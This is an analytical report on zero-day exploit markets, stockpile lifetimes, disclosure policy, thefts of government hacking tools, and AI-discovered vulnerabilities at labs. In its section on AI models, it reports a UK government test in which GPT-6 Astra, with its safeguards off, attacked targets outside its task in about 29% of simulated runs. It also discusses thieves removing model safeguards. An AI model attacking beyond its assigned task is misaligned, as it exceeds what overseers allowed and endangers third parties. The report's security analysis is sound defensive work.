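These are advertised offers, not records of sales. A broker may name a huge sum to attract attention, or pay more in private than it advertises. SecurityWeek reported that Operation Zero's chief executive, Sergey Zelenyuk, said Zerodium and Crowdfense were probably offering more than their public lists showed, though he had an obvious interest in making his own $20 million offer look normal. One research firm told Ablon and Bogart that it charged three to five times Zerodium's listed prices. But Ablon and Bogart also found that most exploits on the government market sold for $50,000 to $100,000. The highest advertised prices are for the rarest products,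 complete exploit chains that work against fully updated phones.

An attacker who wants to get into a company's network may not need such an expensive exploit. Operation Zero offered at most $200,000 for an exploit against SonicWall or FortiGate firewalls, which many companies place between their own network and the internet. Charrier and colleagues found that just over half of the zero-day attacks they could attribute to state espionage groups in 2025 targeted security products and devices at the edge of a network.

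### How long flaws last and how often others find them

Ablon and Bogart got their data from a vulnerability research group they call BUSBY to protect its identity. Some of its researchers had worked for states, and states used many of its products. The records covered 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016 and excluded another 20 to 30 that were too sensitive to share. They showed when BUSBY decided a flaw was worth developing an exploit for, when the exploit was ready, and whether and when an outsider found the same flaw. In March 2016, more than half of the flaws were still unknown to the public.

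Because so many of the flaws were still alive, an average based only on the dead ones would have been too short. Ablon and Bogart therefore used survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. They estimated a mean life of 6.9 years from discovery, with a range of uncertainty from 5.4 to 8.8 years. Individual flaws varied much more, with a quarter lasting less than 1.5 years and another quarter more than 9.5. No type of flaw or product clearly lasted longer than others, though with so few deaths the study could have missed a real difference. Flaws that BUSBY had bought from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years on average.

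Ablon and Bogart also measured collisions, in which outsiders found and disclosed a flaw that BUSBY held. The median rate was 0.87% over 90 days and 5.76% over a year. When they treated all 14 years as a single period, the rate was 40%. An owner who regularly checks the stockpile and removes flaws that have been disclosed will therefore see a much lower rate than one who never does.

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found far more rediscovery. It examined more than 2,600 flaws that researchers had reported for fixing and counted how often more than one party had found the same flaw. The revised figures, from October 2017, are 12.7% overall, 10.8% for the Chrome browser between 2009 and 2017, and 21.9% for Android between 2016 and 2017. In both products, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first disclosure. The gap between the two studies is therefore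 wider than the difference between 5.76% and 12.7%, because more than 6% of Chrome flaws had a second finder within one month, while outsiders found less than 1% of BUSBY's flaws within three months.

Most of this gap probably comes from differences in the flaws studied. People who hunt for rewards often run similar tools on the same popular products, so several can easily find the same flaw. BUSBY's customers wanted flaws that would stay secret, and Ablon and Bogart suggest that researchers serving such customers look for different flaws and use different methods. The two teams also counted different events. *Taking Stock* required only two reports of the same flaw, whereas a BUSBY flaw had to become public to count.

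Neither study measures how often a rival intelligence service holds the same flaw, which is what a government would most like to know. A rival would keep its discovery secret, so the overlap would not appear in either study's data. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* raises this objection, and Ablon and Bogart themselves say the assumption that public discoveries can stand in for secret ones is weak. The true rate could be lower, because far more people search in public than in any one agency, or higher, because rival agencies look for the same kinds of flaws.

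BUSBY may not be typical either. Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* reported that an exploit seller disagreed with RAND, saying the usual shelf life was closer to one year, and three at most. These data are also all about ten years old. ForkLog writes that faster updates from Apple and Google have since shortened the life of phone exploits, and AI tools that find flaws may shorten it further.

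### How large a stockpile could be

If the number of flaws in a stockpile stays constant, it equals the number added each year multiplied by their mean life. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that an agency adds 20 zero-days a year and that they last as long as BUSBY's:

20 × 6.9 = 138 flaws in stock

138 × 0.057 ≈ 8 flaws that become known to others each year

The total of 138 assumes that the agency has added 20 flaws a year for a long time, discards none early and loses none to theft. After seven years the stockpile would have reached only about two-thirds of that size. To stay at 138, it must also lose 20 flaws a year, and collisions account for only 8 of them. The other 12 would have to disappear in other ways, for example when programmers rewrite the code. Part of the difference may come from the data, since Ablon and Bogart calculated the two figures in different ways and they may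 not match exactly.

The result depends heavily on the mean life. At 1.4 years, the figure for the flaws BUSBY bought, the same 20 additions a year would support a stockpile of only 28. Aschenbrenner's "dozens" a year is therefore not enough to show that any state has hundreds in reserve. His figure of seven years agrees with RAND's estimate, but that estimate is a mean from a single supplier.

A phone attack that relies on several flaws can fail sooner than a single flaw would, because losing any one of them breaks the chain. The Triangulation chain needed four zero-days. If each flaw lasted 6.9 years on average, with a constant and independent risk of being lost, a chain of four would last about 1.7 years on average. An agency can often repair a chain by replacing the lost flaw with a suitable one from its stockpile. Ablon and Bogart thought that a few spares for a given product might be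 enough.

### Keeping or disclosing: the American process

Every flaw that a government keeps secret also leaves its own citizens and companies exposed. American agencies weigh this risk in the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), which the government created in 2010 and kept secret until 2014. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* describes the steps. An agency that discovers a zero-day sends a description and a recommendation to a secretariat, which has one business day to tell the other agencies. Those agencies then have five days to say how disclosure or secrecy would affect their work. If they cannot agree, the review board votes. Its members include the NSA, the CIA and Cyber Command, which have uses for such flaws, and departments such as Homeland Security and Energy.

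If the board decides to disclose a flaw, the agency has seven business days to do so. If the board decides to keep the flaw secret, it reviews that decision every year. If the government learns that criminals or a foreign state are exploiting the flaw, the members have one business day to reconsider. In 2014 Michael Daniel, then the White House cybersecurity coordinator, listed some of the questions that matter: how much critical infrastructure relies on the product, how much harm an enemy could do, how badly the government needs the intelligence, and whether there is another way to get it. He also asked whether an agency could use a flaw briefly and then disclose it.

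The government has claimed that it discloses more than 90% of the flaws it reviews. The only public count is in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. In fiscal year 2023, the government disclosed 39 flaws, of which 29 were new to the process and 10 were ones it had kept in earlier years. The number it decided to keep is secret, and the intelligence agencies do not record how many of the disclosed flaws vendors fixed.

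If the 29 new disclosures in 2023 were 90% of that year's new cases, the board kept about three. But a stockpile that gains three reviewed flaws a year cannot disclose ten a year for long, so either 2023 was unusual or agencies had been keeping more than the 90% figure suggests. That figure also leaves out flaws that never go through review. An agency may skip review for a flaw bought under a non-disclosure agreement or received from a foreign government under a formal understanding. A seller who wants to sell the same flaw to several customers will ask for a non-disclosure agreement, so the exemption covers flaws that others are especially likely to hold.

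Even critics such as Herr and Schneier (2017), in *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities*, accept that a modern intelligence service has to keep access to some flaws in order to reach its targets. Ablon and Bogart's low collision rate strengthens the case for keeping them. Fixing one flaw gives users little extra protection if the software contains many similar ones, and an enemy probably doesn't have the same flaw if usable ones are very hard to find. A country that discloses every flaw it finds also helps its rivals protect themselves while they keep their own stockpiles.

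The case for disclosure is strongest for software that almost everyone uses. In the illustrative stockpile, a yearly risk of 5.7% per flaw means eight flaws a year that someone else could use against the agency's own country. Herr told CyberScoop that if rediscovery is as common as his team found, agencies should keep fewer flaws or examine each decision more strictly. The first version of *Taking Stock*, from July 2017, suggested that flaws the US kept secret and others rediscovered might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year. That claim relied on an estimate of how many flaws the NSA was using, and it does not appear in the abstract of the October revision. Thieves can also steal the stockpile, and only disclosure removes that risk.

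The VEP is meant to separate these cases, but outsiders can't tell how well it works. Between 2010 and 2013, the agencies did not follow their own rules. Katie Moussouris, a former Microsoft security strategist, doubts that the board can judge the risks, because even vendors often don't know how many hospitals or banks have equipment containing their code. A president can change any part of the process except the duty to report to Congress, which is law. Jason Healey of Columbia University told Zero Day that the Trump administration might make secrecy the default.

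In June 2026, President Trump ordered a separate clearinghouse that will use AI models to find flaws faster and distribute fixes, according to Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026). The NSA takes part. Faster repair would make many stockpiled flaws unusable sooner, including those held by US agencies, but it doesn't determine which flaws the agencies may keep.

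### China's reporting rule

China collects vulnerabilities first from vendors, which must report flaws to the government. *Sleight of hand*, an Atlantic Council report by Cary and Del Rosso (2023), explains that three government bodies issued the regulations in July 2021, with effect from that September. Companies have 48 hours to report a flaw, according to Intrinsec's *China vulnerabilities as a strategic resource* (2024). The Record's *Vulnerability laws create ‘bug bounties with Chinese characteristics’* reports that the rule applies to any business operating in China, and that companies must report a flaw before they patch it or announce it publicly. The regulations also ban the illegal collection and sale of flaws, and they forbid publishing details of flaws without police consent during major national events.

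The rule has a plausible defensive purpose, because a government that hears of a flaw early can protect its own networks and press the vendor for a fix. Vendors face penalties if they fail to release patches, according to The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules*. In the same article, the policy analyst Dmitri Alperovitch said the law codifies some responsible disclosure practices, but called it sweeping and warned that it threatens researchers with the police.

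The main objection is that the reports also reach Chinese intelligence. According to Duo's *How Security Flaws Became a National Resource in China*, Cary and Del Rosso found that the rule gives the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, access to flaws that earlier rules had not captured. At least some foreign companies complied. One received no reports in return about flaws others had found in its products, and saw a "significant decrease" in reports from China. If that experience is common, the rule makes foreign products less safe even if Chinese intelligence never uses the reports.

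The rule gives an intelligence service a steady supply of flaws without the search and purchase costs that other services have to pay. Unlike the flaws in a stockpile such as BUSBY, most of these will not last for years, because the vendor already knows about each one and is presumably fixing it. They are useful mainly in the days or weeks before the patch is released, and in the time customers take to install it.

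Like China, the EU requires vendors to report vulnerabilities to the state early. Since 11 September 2026, its Cyber Resilience Act has set reporting deadlines of 24 hours, 72 hours and 14 days (*Policy Pulse*, 2026). The first deadline is shorter than China's, but the duty covers flaws that attackers are already exploiting, so it gives a government far fewer secret flaws to misuse.

### Zero-days seen in use

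Charrier and colleagues counted 90 zero-days that attackers exploited in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. Google could attribute 42 of the 90, including 18 to commercial surveillance companies, according to The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* (2026). For the first time, more were attributed to these companies than to traditional state espionage groups, though many of the companies' customers are governments. Chinese-linked groups used at least 10 zero-days in 2025, compared with 5 in 2024 and 12 in 2023. These numbers show no clear effect of the 2021 reporting rule, but they are too small and incomplete to rule one out.

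The count is a lower bound because it includes a zero-day only after someone has detected the attack and disclosed the flaw. Firewalls and routers usually cannot run the software that companies use to detect intruders, so Charrier and colleagues believe their figure of 14 zero-days in network-edge devices is too low. They also think attackers have become better at hiding. Older counts rise as investigators discover past attacks. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Reveal 75 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities Exploited in 2024* (2025) gives Google's first counts as 75 for 2024 and 98 for 2023, and Google has since raised both.

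Even a complete count of the zero-days used in attacks would not give the size of the stockpiles, because it would leave out unused flaws. It would not give the number of attacks either, because one phone attack may need three or more zero-days and a single firewall flaw may let an attacker into hundreds of companies.

### Why an attack costs less than an exploit

A government that pays $7 million for a phone exploit can use it on many phones. If it attacks 500 before Apple fixes the flaw, the exploit costs $14,000 per phone, plus the operators' work. An agency that develops its own exploits doesn't pay the market price. Ablon and Bogart concluded that most of this price reflects scarcity and the exploit's value to the buyer, not labour.

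The full cost of keeping exploits ready is still large. RAND estimated that maintaining at least five working weapons would cost the US military's Joint Cyber Weapons programme $125 million to $375 million over five years. For exactly five weapons, that is $5 million to $15 million per weapon per year. Few criminal groups could afford that, but a state can spread the cost over all the operations that use the weapon.

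For a state considering one more attack, the risk of being caught matters more than the money spent. If the victim captures the exploit and the vendor fixes the flaw, the state can no longer use it against other targets either. So a state will often try known flaws and stolen passwords first, and keep its best exploits for targets that justify the risk. A leading AI lab could well be one of those targets, so it can't count on a $7 million price to protect it. But it can make attackers more likely to be caught by recording its network traffic, as Kaspersky did.

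## When stockpiles are stolen

A government can lose an exploit without using it, because thieves can copy the files in a stockpile and leave the originals in place. Since 2016 the NSA, the CIA and a US government contractor have lost hacking tools this way.

### The Shadow Brokers and EternalBlue

On 13 August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers posted a set of hacking tools online and offered to auction more. The Intercept soon matched an identifying string in the files to one in an unpublished NSA manual that Snowden had leaked, which left little doubt about where the tools came from. Most of the free tools were for breaking into firewalls. The newest files dated from 2013, yet Cisco still had to fix a flaw it had not known about. It had lasted for at least three years, which fits Ablon and Bogart's finding that many flaws last a long time.

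The auction attracted few bids. In January 2017 the group listed Windows tools for sale, and on 14 April it published them for free. They included EternalBlue, an exploit for the part of Windows that shares files and printers across a network. The flaw was a memory error, like the one in FORCEDENTRY, that occurred when Windows converted a list from an old format. The attack needed no action by the user, so a malicious program could use it to spread from computer to computer.

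Microsoft had released a fix on 14 March, a month before the leak. The Washington Post reported that the NSA had used EternalBlue for more than five years and warned Microsoft only after learning of the theft. Many organisations had still not installed the fix on 12 May, when the WannaCry worm began to encrypt computers and demand a ransom. It hit more than 200,000 machines in about 150 countries and disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. On 27 June, NotPetya entered Ukrainian companies through an update to accounting software, then spread using EternalBlue and passwords it found in the memory of infected machines. The passwords allowed it to reach computers that had the fix. The White House estimated the damage at more than $10 billion.

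The US government blamed North Korea for WannaCry and the Russian military for NotPetya, so the best-known users of the stolen exploit, EternalBlue, were other states. Criminals also used it later in 2017 to spread Retefe, a program for stealing from bank accounts, according to iVerify (2026), which sells phone security software.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the leak to the theft of Tomahawk missiles from the US military and blamed governments for stockpiling flaws. Far fewer computers would have been exposed in 2017 if the NSA had disclosed the flaw years earlier, though the agency's defenders could answer that users had 59 days to install the fix before WannaCry. Theft also weakens the argument that flaws can be kept secret because others rarely find the same ones, since one thief could expose a whole stockpile in a day.

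The public still does not know how the Shadow Brokers got the files. Two insiders were taking secret material home at the time. Harold Martin, a contractor, hoarded some 50 terabytes of data over about two decades, and Nghia Pho, who worked in the NSA's hacking unit, kept classified files on a home computer. Both went to prison, but prosecutors charged neither with supplying the Shadow Brokers.

At least one rival had some of the tools before the leak. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that Buckeye, a group linked to China, had used variants of NSA tools since March 2016. Symantec thought Buckeye might have rebuilt them after observing an NSA attack. If so, the agency lost these tools by using them, and securing its own files better would not have prevented the loss.

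### Vault 7

On 7 March 2017, WikiLeaks began publishing Vault 7, a collection of more than 8,000 documents about the CIA's hacking tools for phones, computers and televisions. The files came from the agency's Center for Cyber Intelligence, whose developers worked on a separate internal network. Joshua Schulte, one of those developers, had copied them in the spring of 2016. Prosecutors said he used administrator access that his managers thought they had revoked.

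A CIA task force investigated the theft, and Senator Ron Wyden released part of its October 2017 report in 2020. The task force found that the centre had put building weapons ahead of protecting them, and it called everyday security "woefully lax". Staff shared administrator passwords. Most sensitive tools were not in separate compartments, so people could open files they did not need for their work. The centre had no effective controls on copying data to removable drives and did not monitor what users did on the network.

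Because of these gaps, the task force could only estimate that the thief took between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. The CIA didn't notice the theft until WikiLeaks announced it about a year later. The task force admitted that the agency might still not have known if the thief had given the data to a foreign state that kept it secret.

The poor security also made it harder to convict Schulte. At his first trial, in 2020, his lawyers argued that many other people could have taken the files, and the jury failed to agree on the main charges. A second jury convicted him in 2022. In 2024 a judge sentenced him to 40 years in prison, which also covered his conviction for possessing child sexual abuse images.

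### Peter Williams and Operation Zero

In the Trenchant case, a thief repeatedly sold working exploits for more than three years. Trenchant, a unit of the American defence contractor L3Harris, develops zero-day exploits for the US government and selected allies. The thief was its general manager, an Australian named Peter Williams. *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia* (Uren, 2025) reports that he worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency from about 2007 to the mid-2010s. He then joined Linchpin Labs, one of the two firms that L3Harris bought to form Trenchant.

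From April 2022 to August 2025, Williams used his access to the company's secure network to steal at least eight exploit components. He sold them under written contracts to a Russian broker, which paid in cryptocurrency for each delivery and promised further payments for support, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia in *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. The support payments make sense because any update can stop an exploit from working. The contracts were worth up to $4 million, and Williams received $1.3 million.

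That comes to about $160,000 per component, or $500,000 if the broker had paid the contracts in full. Operation Zero advertised $20 million for a phone exploit, though the prices aren't directly comparable because a component may be only one part of an exploit chain. Still, the broker seems to have bought state-grade components cheaply. Williams admitted that the thefts cost his employer $35 million.

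In October 2024 the FBI told Trenchant that a foreign broker had some of its tools. The company opened an internal investigation and had Williams, whom it had recently promoted to general manager, oversee it directly. According to Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*, the company then fired one of his subordinates, and prosecutors say Williams stood by while that person took the blame. He found out that a broker in South Korea was selling some of the code he had sold to the Russians, but he kept selling. In June 2025 he signed a contract for another $500,000 and sent the code days before he met the FBI to discuss the thefts, according to Zero Day (2025). The U.S. Attorney's Office says his dealings with the Russian broker continued after the FBI had interviewed him about them.

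In October 2025, Williams pleaded guilty to two counts of stealing trade secrets. Judge Loren AliKhan sentenced him to 87 months in prison on 24 February 2026. She noted that he had acknowledged harming the intelligence communities of the United States and Australia, according to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. CyberScoop's *Ex-L3Harris executive sentenced to 87 months in prison for selling zero-day exploits* reports that prosecutors did not accuse Trenchant or L3Harris of wrongdoing.

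The Justice Department did not name the employer or the buyer. Bloomberg Government's *Hacking Firm Boss Pleads Guilty to Stealing, Selling Secrets* (2025) identified the employer as Trenchant. On the day of the sentencing, the Treasury named the buyer as Operation Zero and sanctioned the broker and its head, Sergey Zelenyuk. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) describes these as the first sanctions under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act. According to Nextgov's *Treasury sanctions Russian firm* (2026), the Treasury also sanctioned Oleg Kucherov, an alleged associate of Operation Zero whom it suspects of belonging to the ransomware group Trickbot. His alleged ties to both groups suggest a possible route from the broker to criminals, although the Treasury did not claim that Trickbot received the stolen tools.

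Much less is known about what the buyers did with the stolen tools. The Treasury says Operation Zero resold them to "at least one unauthorized user". When Williams pleaded guilty, US Attorney Jeanine Pirro said attackers had "likely" used the tools against many victims, but she did not identify any (Justice Department, *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*). At the sentencing, she described the tools' potential, saying they would have given Russia access to millions of devices.

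### Coruna

A week after the sentencing, Google described an iPhone exploit kit that had passed through at least three sets of hands. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) counts 23 exploits in the kit, in five complete chains. They covered iOS 13.0 to 17.2.1, released between September 2019 and December 2023. Like DarkSword, Coruna attacks through infected web pages, so it is not strictly zero-click. A hidden part of the page checks the phone's model and iOS version and loads a matching exploit.

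Google first captured parts of the kit in February 2025, when a customer of a surveillance company was using it on selected targets. That summer, a suspected Russian espionage group hid it on Ukrainian websites, including those of shops and local services, and attacked only selected visitors from one area. By the end of the year, criminals operating from China had put it on many fake financial websites, where it attacked iPhone users in any country. Spencer Parker of iVerify told CyberScoop that it had affected at least 42,000 devices.

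The criminals seem to have added their own spying program to exploits that someone else had written. The exploits came with detailed notes in native English, whereas the spying program wrote its log messages in Chinese, and Google suspects that a language model produced some of its comments. The program looked for cryptocurrency wallets and searched the device owner's notes for phrases such as "bank account". On one site, the criminals mistakenly installed a test version that left the exploits and their internal names readable, which helped Google.

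Coruna stopped if it found the phone in Lockdown Mode. This is useful evidence for the setting, whose value is otherwise hard to judge. It does not prove that the exploits would have failed, because the attackers may have wanted to avoid cautious users who might report an attack. Updates gave firmer protection, since Apple had fixed the newest of the kit's browser flaws on 22 January 2024, more than a year before Google first saw Coruna in use.

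Google does not say who built the kit. It calls the kit's route between the three users "unclear" and suspects a market in second-hand zero-days. iVerify links the kit to the United States, but with varying certainty. Its press release refers to "some evidence" of a leaked US government framework, while its *Coruna Executive Summary* (2026), published the same day, lists the kit as "Built by the United States". iVerify co-founder Rocky Cole based this view on the quality of the code and its resemblance to modules that others had publicly attributed to the US government. His judgement is informed, but iVerify used the discovery to promote its own product.

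The most specific claim about Coruna's origin comes from two former L3Harris employees, who told TechCrunch that Trenchant had developed at least part of it. Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026) concludes from the TechCrunch report that the kit is "definitely" American. Both former employees knew the company's iPhone tools, so they could recognise them, but they spoke anonymously and outsiders can't check their account.

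Google found that two of the kit's exploits use flaws that the attackers in Operation Triangulation had used as zero-days. Anyone could have learned about those flaws from Kaspersky's publications, so this alone reveals little about the developer. Kaspersky's own analysis provides stronger evidence. According to a summary by the news aggregator daily.dev (2026), Kaspersky found that one of the kit's kernel exploits is a direct update of the one in Triangulation. If so, Coruna's developers either wrote the earlier exploit or had its code, though this would not show which country they worked for.

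It is plausible but unproven that Williams sold Coruna to Operation Zero and that Operation Zero passed it to Russian intelligence. The dates and the account of the two former employees are consistent with this theory. However, the official statements about Williams do not name the tools he stole, and Google's report does not mention him. The first user Google saw was also a surveillance company's customer, not the suspected Russian group.

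### State tools in weaker hands

RAND's classes work less well once tools are stolen, because a group can then use exploits it couldn't have developed itself. Cole estimated that Coruna cost millions of dollars to build, more than the $1 million budget of an OC3 operation. The same operation could buy several components at the average price Williams received. A lab that prepares only for criminals may therefore face exploits from an OC5 programme.

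The buyers do not get the rest of that programme. They may have no one who can replace an exploit after the vendor fixes the flaw, and they lack the access a state has built up over decades. By the time Coruna reached criminals, it worked only on phones whose owners had not updated them for almost two years. Prompt updates would also have fixed the flaw that EternalBlue used. But Google warns that several groups now have Coruna's advanced techniques and can combine them with new flaws.

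The danger is greatest between the theft and its discovery, when the vendor may still not know about the flaws. In the Williams case, this period lasted about two and a half years, from the first thefts to the FBI's warning. An owner that knows of a theft can warn the vendors, as the NSA reportedly did with Microsoft. The statements on the Williams case do not mention whether anyone warned the vendors about the eight components he stole.

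### Trusted people with access

Aschenbrenner complains that AI labs do hardly any background checks. The CIA and the NSA check their staff thoroughly, but Schulte, Martin and Pho all held clearances. These cases show that a lab needs controls that still work when it has trusted the wrong person. They don't show that vetting is worthless, since nobody outside the agencies knows how many thieves it has kept out.

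Several of the CIA's failures had ordinary remedies: individual administrator accounts, blocks on removable drives, access limited to what each person needs for work, and records of who copies what. An AI lab has as much reason as the CIA to adopt them. By the task force's upper estimate, Schulte took 34 terabytes, easily enough to hold the weights of a large model.

Williams would have been harder to stop, because he ran the company and oversaw the search for the thief. A senior manager can approve exceptions and steer an investigation. A lab can reduce this risk by requiring a second person to approve any export of its most sensitive files, even when an executive requests it, and by having someone outside the management chain review the access records. Neither Trenchant nor the CIA discovered its loss through its own monitoring. Trenchant learned of its loss from the FBI, and the CIA learned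 of its own from WikiLeaks.

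## Vulnerabilities found by AI and the labs that hold them

Until recently, only specialist teams such as BUSBY could find large numbers of zero-days. In 2026, AI models began doing much of the searching. The companies that build the most capable models now hold thousands of possible flaws that nobody has fixed, and they have the means to find more.

### What the models have found

In February 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 serious flaws in open-source software. Many people had already tested this code, and some of the flaws were decades old. *America's Next Top (Cyber) Model* (Uren, 2026) explains that the model studied past fixes and looked for similar mistakes that programmers had missed elsewhere. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic showed that, given only a short prompt, the model could find a flaw in the publishing platform Ghost and write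 a program that stole administrator logins. When a journalist repeated the experiment, the model found the flaw but would only write a harmless test to prove it was real.

On 7 April Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations early access to a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, so that they could repair important software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from 22 May, says the project found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in its first weeks. The Hacker News (2026) reported that 6,202 of them were in open-source projects. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations.

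The number of flaws found then grew quickly. According to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, Anthropic's partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and its own scan of open-source software found 5,500 more by October. More than 33,000 of the total were of high or critical severity. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* notes that the partners' figure comes from a survey that only 33 organisations answered. Anthropic expects the true number to be at least five times higher, but outsiders cannot see what each partner counted as verified.

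In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI rated its own model GPT-6 Astra Critical for cyber capability, the highest level in its safety framework and one that none of its earlier models had reached. Under the 2025 version of that framework, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

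The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested an early version of Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack through a supplier on targets outside its task in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The test measured how often the models attacked without being asked to, so it gives little evidence of how many unknown flaws they could find in real software.

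### How many flaws were real, and how many were fixed

A model's report of a flaw protects nobody until someone confirms the flaw, tells the software's maintainers, and gets a fix to users. Anthropic says these steps now limit progress more than finding flaws does. eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* reports that serious flaws took about two weeks to fix on average, and that some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained in June that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic would not release enough detail for others to check its data.

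Anthropic publishes a ledger of some findings and their status. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, has analysed it several times since June. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) covers the position in September, and VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) covers November. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives a later count.

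| Date in 2026 | What the count covers | Number | Patched | Share patched | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | High or critical flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers | 530 | 75 | 14% | eWeek |
| September | All findings from Anthropic's scan, confirmed or not | 26,153 | 202 | 0.8% | Garrity |
| October | Verified flaws found by 33 organisations and Anthropic | about 134,500 | over 9,300 | about 7% | CNA, Punto Informatico |
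| Early November | All findings from Anthropic's scan, confirmed or not | 37,966 | 217 | 0.6% | VulnCheck |
| Late November | Vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects | 5,087 | 629 | 12% | EconoTimes |

The lowest percentages are the least fair to the maintainers, who can't fix flaws that nobody has reported to them. The October figure comes mostly from companies that searched their own code and can repair it without waiting for a volunteer. The two November counts of patches, 217 and 629, are harder to reconcile. The ledger may have been out of date, since Anthropic had not updated it between May and early September. By any of these counts, most of the flaws were still unfixed.

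The quality of the findings is also in dispute. Anthropic claims that 94.2% are genuine, up from 90.8%, but Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that people had reviewed only about 6,000 of some 29,000. VulnCheck asks how the rate accounts for 1,654 duplicates and 419 findings that Anthropic withdrew. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. curl's standards may be unusually strict, and a rejected report can still describe an ordinary bug. But the curl result is so far below 94% that the claimed rate needs an independent check.

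### Whether stockpiles will shrink or grow

When more people use AI to search the same software, they more often find flaws that a government has stockpiled, and vendors fix them sooner. But the government can use similar models to replace the flaws it loses. Uren argues that the NSA and the US military's Cyber Command "simply must have" such tools, because finding and exploiting flaws is a core part of their work.

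The illustrative stockpile described earlier gained 20 flaws a year, which lasted 6.9 years on average, for a total of 138. Suppose AI halves their mean life to 3.45 years:

20 × 3.45 = 69 flaws, if the agency finds no more than before

40 × 3.45 = 138 flaws, if it finds twice as many

100 × 3.45 = 345 flaws, if it finds five times as many

The stockpile grows if the agency's discoveries increase by a larger factor than the flaws' lifetimes shrink. Without extra discoveries, it would shrink, but slowly. If every flaw faces the same constant risk, the agency would still have about 121 flaws a year after the change. Attacks that need several flaws would be affected sooner, because a chain of four would last about ten months on average instead of 1.7 years.

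So far, AI has probably done more to refill stockpiles than to empty them. A stockpiled flaw stays usable until a patch reaches the target, and the patch counts for Glasswing are low, whereas an agency can use a new flaw as soon as it has a working exploit. However, nobody outside the agencies knows how many flaws they have found with AI. Anthropic vets the organisations that get its least restricted models, jointly with the US government for the most sensitive work. This may give defenders and American agencies a head start, but it won't last if rivals build their own models.

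An agency could settle much of the question by checking what share of its stockpile appears in the flaws that AI projects report, and how that share changes each year. It would also have to count its own new finds. Outsiders could get a rough answer if two labs searched the same program separately and compared their lists. Biologists use a similar method to estimate how many fish live in a lake:

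total flaws ≈ (flaws found by the first lab × flaws found by the second) ÷ flaws found by both

If two labs each found 100 flaws in a program and 50 were on both lists, the program would have about 200 in total, and fixing everything on the lists would leave about 50. If only 5 were on both lists, the total would be about 2,000, and more than 1,800 would remain for an agency to find. The method assumes the searches are independent, but similar models probably miss similar flaws, so the true total could be higher.

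The duplicates in Anthropic's ledger cannot replace this test. Their number rose from 2 in September to 1,654 in November, which looks more like a change in record-keeping than a sudden rise in rediscovery. It is also unclear how many matched someone else's findings and how many repeated Anthropic's own.

### A stockpile inside the lab

In early November, Anthropic's public ledger contained 7,349 of its 37,966 findings, which leaves about 30,600 unlisted. Some of these are mistakes, and Anthropic may have reported others privately. But if even one in ten is a usable vulnerability, the company knows of about 3,000 unlisted zero-days, more than 20 times the illustrative stockpile. This comparison overstates the difference, since BUSBY kept only flaws worth turning into exploits. Anthropic is also collecting flaws for repair rather than attack, but a thief could still use any that remain open.

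A lab's list of flaws gives a state a reason to break in even if it has no interest in the lab's models. The list is a small amount of text, so it is much easier to copy than terabytes of weights, and a thief needs no large computers to use it. If the lab has also written exploits to prove that the flaws are real, the thief doesn't have to write them. The Shadow Brokers case showed how much damage one stolen set of tools can do. Glasswing's partners have the same problem on a smaller scale, because each keeps a list of weaknesses in its own systems. Maintainers do too, because they receive sensitive reports by email.

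Someone who steals the weights of such a model could keep searching for vulnerabilities after the lab's own list is out of date. The thief could choose the targets and try to remove the safeguards that stop customers from using the model to write exploits. This makes the weights more valuable to an intelligence service than their use as a chatbot would suggest.

Findings are currently piling up faster than maintainers can deal with them. Between September and November, Anthropic added almost 12,000 findings and recorded 15 more fixes. The exposure may still be brief, because a stolen list loses value with every patch and Anthropic expects many companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview soon. States with their own models could then find many of the same flaws without having to steal them.

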